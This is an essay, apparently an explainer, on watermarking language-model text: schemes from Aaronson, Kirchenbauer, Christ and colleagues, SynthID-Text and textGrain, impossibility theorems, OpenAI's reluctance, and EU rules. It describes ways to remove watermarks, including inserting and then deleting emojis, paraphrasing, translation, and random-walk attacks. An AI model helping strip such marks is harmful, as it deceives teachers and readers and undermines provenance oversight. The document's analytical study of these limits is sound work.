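For a single answer, Aaronson is right, and the alarm-clock proof shows why. One pair of examples couldn't settle the matter, since two unmarked answers to the same prompt also differ. Fernandez and colleagues compared many answers, using three sizes of Meta's LLaMA model on six sets of questions, and Aaronson's watermark never changed a model's average score by more than 0.3 points. This evidence is weaker than it looks. On one set of programming problems, the smallest model scored exactly 12.80% without the watermark and with all seven versions of it, so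 it probably had little choice there and wrote much the same programs each time.

Gruber's worry fits a different kind of watermark better. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes one that uses the key to divide the vocabulary into "green" tokens and the rest, with a new division at each step. The software makes green tokens more likely, and the detector counts them. At a typical strength, the software multiplies the probability of each green token by about 7.4, then rescales all the probabilities to add up to 100%. If the choice is between two equally likely tokens and only one is green, the software picks the green one 88% of the time. If the right token has a probability of 99% but isn't green, and the remaining 1% is all green, the chance of a wrong token rises from 1% to about 7%.

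Kirchenbauer and colleagues describe the effect on quality as negligible, but in the LLaMA comparison their scheme lowered the two smaller models' scores by about 0.7 to 2.1 points on average. Its strength is adjustable, and at the strongest settings it detected more watermarked text than Aaronson's did. One of Aaronson's commenters noticed that Gruber had linked to a demonstration of this kind of watermark, which may explain part of the quarrel.

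### When the same words come round again

Aaronson's scheme has a flaw that a user could notice. The proof assumes the numbers are fresh at every step, but they depend only on the key and a run of five tokens. Suppose a model is split 60–40 between two words, and someone asks it the same question 100 times. Without the watermark, it would pick one word about 60 times and the other about 40, but with the watermark it picks the same word all 100 times. Each answer is a fair sample by itself, but the answers are not independent of one another. Aaronson suggested to Filan that one could mix in some true randomness, though this would weaken the signal.

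Repetition can also make a single text worse. When Fernandez and colleagues made the numbers depend on very few earlier tokens, the model repeated itself so often that some of its output was unusable. Longer runs of tokens avoid this but make the watermark more fragile, because each changed word spoils every run that contains it. Aaronson chose runs of five as a compromise. At that length, changing one word in twenty spoils about a quarter of the signal.

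In *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models*, Christ, Gunn and Zamir (2023) removed the flaw. They require that nobody without the key can tell the watermarked model from the original in any feasible amount of computing time, even by sending it as many prompts as they like and choosing each based on earlier answers. Mantri and Wang stress that this is stronger than matching the original model's probabilities in one answer.

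Their scheme treats text as a string of bits. If the model gives the next bit a probability $p$ of being 1, the software writes 1 when a pseudorandom number $u$ is at most $p$, and 0 otherwise. This is similar to Aaronson's rule, and the main difference is where $u$ comes from. The software writes the opening of each answer with true randomness and counts the random bits it uses. Once the count passes a threshold, the opening becomes the answer's serial number, and the software computes every later $u$ from the key, the serial number and the position in the text. Two answers practically never share an opening that took, say, 128 random bits to produce, so each gets its own sequence of $u$ values. The detector has no record of where the opening ended, so it tries every possibility. A variant starts a new serial number at intervals, so that the watermark can be detected in a long enough excerpt.

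This requires a lot of text. At a security level of 128 bits, common in cryptography, the paper's threshold is at least 34,000 bits of entropy, though an engineer could settle for much less. Christ and colleagues also proved that no undetectable scheme can mark answers with very little entropy. When a prompt has only a few likely answers, a user could ask it often enough to see that the watermark had changed how often each one appeared.

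### Rewriting

Aaronson's watermark survives light editing, such as a few inserted words or reordered sentences, because most runs of five tokens stay intact. It doesn't survive thorough rewriting, as he said in his first lecture on it. It also offers no protection when people run a model themselves, because it is a wrapper around the model and they can leave the wrapper off. He told Filan that he didn't know how to build the watermark into the model's weights.

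Later schemes hold up better against editing. Golowich and Moitra (2024) designed undetectable watermarks that survive when an adversary inserts, deletes or replaces a constant fraction of the text. But there may be a limit to how much editing any watermark can survive.

*Watermarks in the Sand*, a paper by Zhang, Edelman, the Harvard computer scientist Boaz Barak and colleagues, calls a watermark "strong" if no attacker with limited computing power can remove it without making the text significantly worse. It proves that strong watermarks are impossible under two assumptions, even if the attacker knows nothing about the key or the scheme. The first is that the attacker can judge how good an answer is. The second is that the attacker can make small random changes that often preserve quality, and that a feasible number of these changes leads to something like a random pick from all the good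 answers.

The Kempner Institute's *Watermarking in the Sand* explains that a detector can avoid frequent false positives only if the vast majority of good answers count as unmarked. An attacker who can move freely from one good answer to another will therefore almost certainly reach an unmarked one. That answer doesn't have to mean the same as the original, since a cheating student only needs another essay that would get the same grade.

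The second assumption is the doubtful one. DavidM, a commenter on Aaronson's blog, thought it nearly amounted to assuming the conclusion, since anyone who can draw a random good answer can obviously remove a watermark. DavidM also doubted that you can get from any good answer to any other through small changes that never lower the quality, and noted that it might take an astronomical number of steps. Another commenter, Alex Selby, suggested that reaching some equally good versions may require a complete rewrite.

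These are fair objections to the theorem as a statement about every possible watermark, but they are less reassuring about the ones that exist. Zhang and colleagues tried their approach on three published schemes, including the one by Kirchenbauer and colleagues, and removed all three watermarks with only a minor loss of quality. They expect the assumptions to become easier to satisfy as models improve. Even so, Barak (2023), in *The Impossibility of (Strong) Watermarking*, said that weak watermarks can be useful, for example by keeping AI text out of training data or making cheating more of a nuisance.

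### Marking the meaning

A watermark in the ideas of a text might survive rewording. Aaronson raised this possibility with Filan in 2023 but wondered whether anyone would want it, since it might restrict GPT to one particular way of writing. By 2026 he was more hopeful, writing that recent work on "semantic" watermarks seems to succeed, though without theoretical guarantees, and should make removal much harder.

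Selby described the method Aaronson had linked to as only half semantic. It uses the meaning of the preceding text to set the pseudorandom numbers, but the mark is still in the choice of individual tokens, so local rewording can gradually remove it. Selby thought a fully semantic watermark with a rigorous limit on false positives might be possible, but expected it either to need more computing power for each answer or to distort the model's probabilities slightly.

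## Why did OpenAI hold the watermark back, and what changed by 2026?

In August 2024, as Aaronson's leave was ending, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had had a working text watermark and detector for about a year. Internal documents described the watermark as 99.9% effective when ChatGPT had written enough of the text. According to The Verge's summary of the Journal's article, *OpenAI won’t watermark ChatGPT text because its users could get caught*, the company was divided over releasing the watermark, which seemed responsible but could cost OpenAI money.

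The Journal also described two surveys that OpenAI ran in April 2023. In one, people around the world favored a tool for detecting AI text by four to one. In the other, 69% of the ChatGPT users surveyed expected such a tool to lead to false accusations. Nearly 30% said they would use ChatGPT less if it had a watermark and a rival didn't, according to a passage that the programmer Simon Willison (2024) quoted on his blog.

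These results are compatible, because most people would benefit from being able to spot AI text, while ChatGPT's users are the ones a detector would catch. The 30% figure applies only if OpenAI introduces a watermark and a rival doesn't. It may also be too high, because it is based on what people said they would do.

### OpenAI's reasons and Aaronson's

OpenAI gave other reasons in public. It called the method promising but said that bad actors could get around it and that it might affect some groups, such as non-native English speakers, more than others. It was still weighing these risks while it looked into alternatives. Search Engine Journal's headline, *OpenAI Scraps ChatGPT Watermarking Plans*, therefore overstated the company's position.

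Aaronson agrees with the first reason. He gives the example of asking a model to put an emoji between every two words and then deleting the emojis. This defeats the watermark because the software computed its secret numbers from runs of tokens that included the emojis. Without them, the detector computes different numbers and finds no pattern.

The harm behind the second reason would come from correct results, since a watermark's false positives don't depend on how well someone writes English. A student who uses ChatGPT to smooth out their English has a better excuse than one who has it write the whole essay, but the detector's result wouldn't show a teacher which of these the student had done.

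Aaronson says that OpenAI's leaders worried mostly that customers would dislike the watermark and leave for a model without one. He worked on the project for two years and would have heard the arguments, though he is describing other people's motives. The company had asked about this risk in its survey of users, which supports his account.

In every account, OpenAI had a tool that worked on unedited text and chose not to release it. The accounts differ on how much each reason mattered. Outsiders can't settle that without the internal documents, and they can't check the 99.9% figure either.

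### The cost of going first

Aaronson calls this a collective-action problem. A watermark costs almost nothing to run and, if done properly, doesn't make the writing worse. Teachers and readers get most of the benefit, while the company risks losing users to a rival that doesn't watermark. If every company started at the same time, users couldn't avoid watermarks by switching. So every company might prefer that they all watermark, yet refuse to go first. That makes watermarking a fairly easy test of whether AI companies can coordinate on safety. If they can't agree on a measure that costs so little, they seem unlikely to agree to delay a valuable model.

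Willison pointed out that rivals also make a watermark less useful, because a determined cheat can use another company's model. An agreement between companies would only partly fix that. Thomas Larsson, a commenter on Aaronson's blog, noted that people can run a Chinese open model on their own computers with no watermark. Alex Selby added that such a model only has to be good enough to reword an essay that a better model wrote.

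Selby saw another difficulty, which gets worse as more companies adopt watermarks. Each company has its own key, so a teacher who wants to know whether any AI wrote a text has to try every company's detector. If 20 independent detectors each wrongly flag 1% of human texts, the chance that at least one flags a given human text is about 18%.

### Google's tournament

Google went first, although no law required it to. By late 2024 it had built a watermark called SynthID-Text into Gemini, published the method in Nature and released the code, The Decoder reported.

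SynthID-Text chooses each token by a knockout tournament. With one round, the software draws two candidates at random according to the model's probabilities. For each candidate, it computes a secret bit, 0 or 1, from the key, the preceding tokens and the candidate itself. A candidate with a 1 beats one with a 0, and a coin toss settles ties. With more rounds, winners play winners, and each round has its own bits. Google's published experiments used 30 rounds, which would require about a billion candidates per token, so the software directly calculates each token's probability of winning instead of drawing the candidates.

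The detector recomputes the bits for every token in the text and averages them. Ordinary text averages 0.5. With one round, a watermarked token averages

$$\frac12+\frac14\left(1-\sum_i p_i^2\right),$$

where $p_i$ is the model's probability for token $i$. That is 0.625 if two tokens are equally likely and 0.5 if one token is certain, so this method too depends on the model having a real choice.

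Alex Meiburg, another of Aaronson's commenters, described a closely comparable case in which two copies of a model each write the next sentence and a secret rule, equally likely to favor either, chooses between them. On average, the chosen sentence is no worse than one picked by tossing a coin.

Google also gave some Gemini users watermarked answers and found no statistically significant difference in thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings compared with unwatermarked answers. This is better evidence on quality than the small benchmark comparisons, because it covers the kinds of questions people actually ask.

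I don't think Google's decision refutes the coordination argument, because Google strictly limited who could use the detector. A student who used Gemini had little to fear from a watermark that the teacher couldn't check. By restricting access, Google avoided much of the disadvantage of going first, but it also withheld much of the watermark's benefit.

Aaronson says this made the watermark of limited use to his academic colleagues, who had been begging him for a way to catch students cheating. He mainly refers them to Pangram, a detector that judges style. One commenter ran his wife's children's book through Pangram, which flagged the first chapter as entirely AI. This is only one anecdote, but a style detector has no secret key that an author could use to dispute a result.

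### California and the European Union

In May 2024, Aaronson wrote that interest in watermarking had "spiked" inside the companies and among legislators in the United States and Europe. He hoped that California would solve the collective-action problem by requiring watermarks. The state's AI transparency law covers images, video and audio but not text, and he says he doesn't know why.

The European Union did include text. Article 50(2) of its AI Act requires companies that offer generative AI to mark its output in a way that machines can detect. This has applied to new systems since August 2, 2026, with extra time for older ones. The law doesn't require a watermark. The European Commission's *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (2026) considers five approaches, including metadata and logging outputs. But metadata is attached to a file, and people mostly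 copy and paste text, which leaves the metadata behind.

A voluntary code of practice explains how companies can comply. About 190 companies and organizations had signed it by the end of July, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, according to Fast Company Middle East. Elon Musk's xAI was not on the list. The code applies to generated text longer than 200 tokens, or about 150 words, according to *AI Is Watermarking Its Own Words* by the law firm ArentFox Schiff. Shorter texts seldom contain enough word choices for a watermark to be detected reliably.

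### Claude

Anthropic announced in August 2026 that new Claude models would watermark their text. The company says in *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) that it is doing this to comply with the AI Act. It describes the method as a version of SynthID-Text, one of a family of approaches that go back to Aaronson's 2022 proposal.

Anthropic watermarks text worldwide, though the law covers only the EU. It says it does so because it doesn't yet have a durable way to limit the watermark by region, and that it will keep evaluating other approaches. Anthropic may therefore be less committed to worldwide watermarking than it appears.

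Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that a press officer who used Claude only to tidy up or translate a press release could end up with an AI signature on it. The risk is small if Claude only corrects the grammar, because nearly all the words are still the writer's and the few corrections may be too little text for the watermark to be detected. But in a translation Claude chooses every word, so the whole text carries the watermark even if every idea is the writer's. OpenAI's concern about people who write in a second language applies to translation.

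Anthropic also expects code to carry less of the watermark than most other text, though comments are one place it can go. That is closer to the view of VZ, the commenter who doubted that code has much entropy, than to Aaronson's. Anthropic hasn't given detection rates that would show how much less of the watermark code carries. In August, The Next Web (2026) criticized the company for publishing nothing on false positives or misses, the numbers a teacher or editor would most need.

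Aaronson thanked the EU and wrote that he was gratified by the credit. He was surprised that "this is actually happening", four years after he had seriously thought about it.

### textGrain

OpenAI followed on October 5, 2026, with a text watermark called textGrain. It had adopted Google's SynthID for images in May and audio in July, but built its own system for text. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) presents textGrain as a response to the AI Act and calls text watermarking an early technology with significant limitations.

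OpenAI planned to watermark eligible text from ChatGPT and Codex, its coding agent, in the EU over the following weeks. Developers anywhere who build on OpenAI's models could turn the watermark on for some of those models, but it would be off by default. OpenAI said it wanted to learn more before making the watermark a global default, according to *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026).

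By then, OpenAI's worry about going first no longer applied in the same way, because Gemini already had a watermark and Claude's was worldwide. But outside the EU, OpenAI could now attract users who wanted to avoid a watermark. That temptation makes such problems hard to solve without a law. OpenAI's argument about circumvention also looks weaker in hindsight, since rewording and translation mostly remove textGrain too, and OpenAI launched it anyway once the law required some kind of mark.

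*textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (2026) places textGrain in a line of work that includes Aaronson's scheme. The paper's test adds up $-\log(1-Y_t)$ over the tokens, which is the score Aaronson's detector uses, with $Y_t$ in place of his $r_t$. The main change is an "entropy budget", which limits how much of the model's randomness the watermark may use up. Aaronson's scheme uses all of it, while textGrain uses less, which weakens the signal but lets the same prompt still get different answers. OpenAI also had his prototype in house, and I'd be surprised if the resemblance were a coincidence.

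### Why 80% and 99.9% don't conflict

OpenAI tested textGrain with the detector set to flag about 1% of unmarked text by mistake. Rijo reports that it caught about 80% of 200-token psychology passages and about 95% of 400-token ones. It did substantially worse on mathematics, where word choice is more constrained. Changing a quarter of the words reduced detection to 17%.

The 99.9% and 80% figures don't show that OpenAI replaced its watermark with a less effective one, because nobody outside the company knows what "99.9% effective" meant. It could be the share of watermarked texts that the detector caught, or the share of all its verdicts that were right. The Journal also reported that figure only for cases with enough text, without saying how much, while the 80% is for passages about as short as the code of practice covers.

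The two watermarks could be equally good, with the difference due to passage length alone. If the detector's scores follow a bell curve and the signal builds up steadily with each token, a rough extrapolation from the two psychology results suggests that textGrain would catch 99.9% of unedited passages at somewhere between 600 and 750 tokens, or around 500 words.

The fall to 17% isn't surprising either. Aaronson's scheme uses runs of five tokens, so changing a quarter of the tokens at random would leave only about 24% of the runs intact ($0.75^5$), though textGrain may use runs of a different length.

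Suppose students hand in 1,000 short passages, 100 of them written by ChatGPT. At these error rates, the detector would catch about 80 of the 100 if they were unedited, and wrongly flag about 9 of the other 900. If the students changed a quarter of the words in each ChatGPT passage, it would catch about 17 and still wrongly flag about 9, so about a third of the accusations would be false. A stricter threshold would avoid most of the false accusations but miss even more of the ChatGPT passages.

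### Who can check a text now

OpenAI said it kept the detector off the public web because it could miss watermarks or produce false positives. Researchers and expert organizations can apply for access, and OpenAI decides case by case. The detector reports only whether it finds an OpenAI watermark and reveals nothing about the user. OpenAI's public checker still handles only images and audio.

It's unclear whether ChatGPT's European users are getting watermarked text yet. When the Japanese company TIMEWELL (2026) updated its guide to AI watermarks on November 6, it still described OpenAI's step as an announcement.

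Anthropic is further along. By early December, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed watermarks for models from Claude Opus 3 to Claude Fable 5.2, though on some older ones the mark may be unreliable if a developer changes settings such as the temperature. The detector is so far only in a private preview, although Aaronson had understood that anyone would be able to check a text for Claude's watermark. The preview is open to eligible organizations, such as regulators, news media, independent researchers and educational organizations, and to some businesses that have to check their own output. Aaronson's colleagues may therefore finally get a detector through their universities, but it will only recognize Claude's watermark.

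People who run their own models can also use Aaronson's original scheme. Mahesh Balan of Claremont Graduate University wrote on Aaronson's blog that vLLM, a popular program for running language models, now offers it as a command-line option. His university plans to have students use its own copy of an open model for their assignments and to check for the watermark to confirm that they did, so the students will have no reason to remove it.
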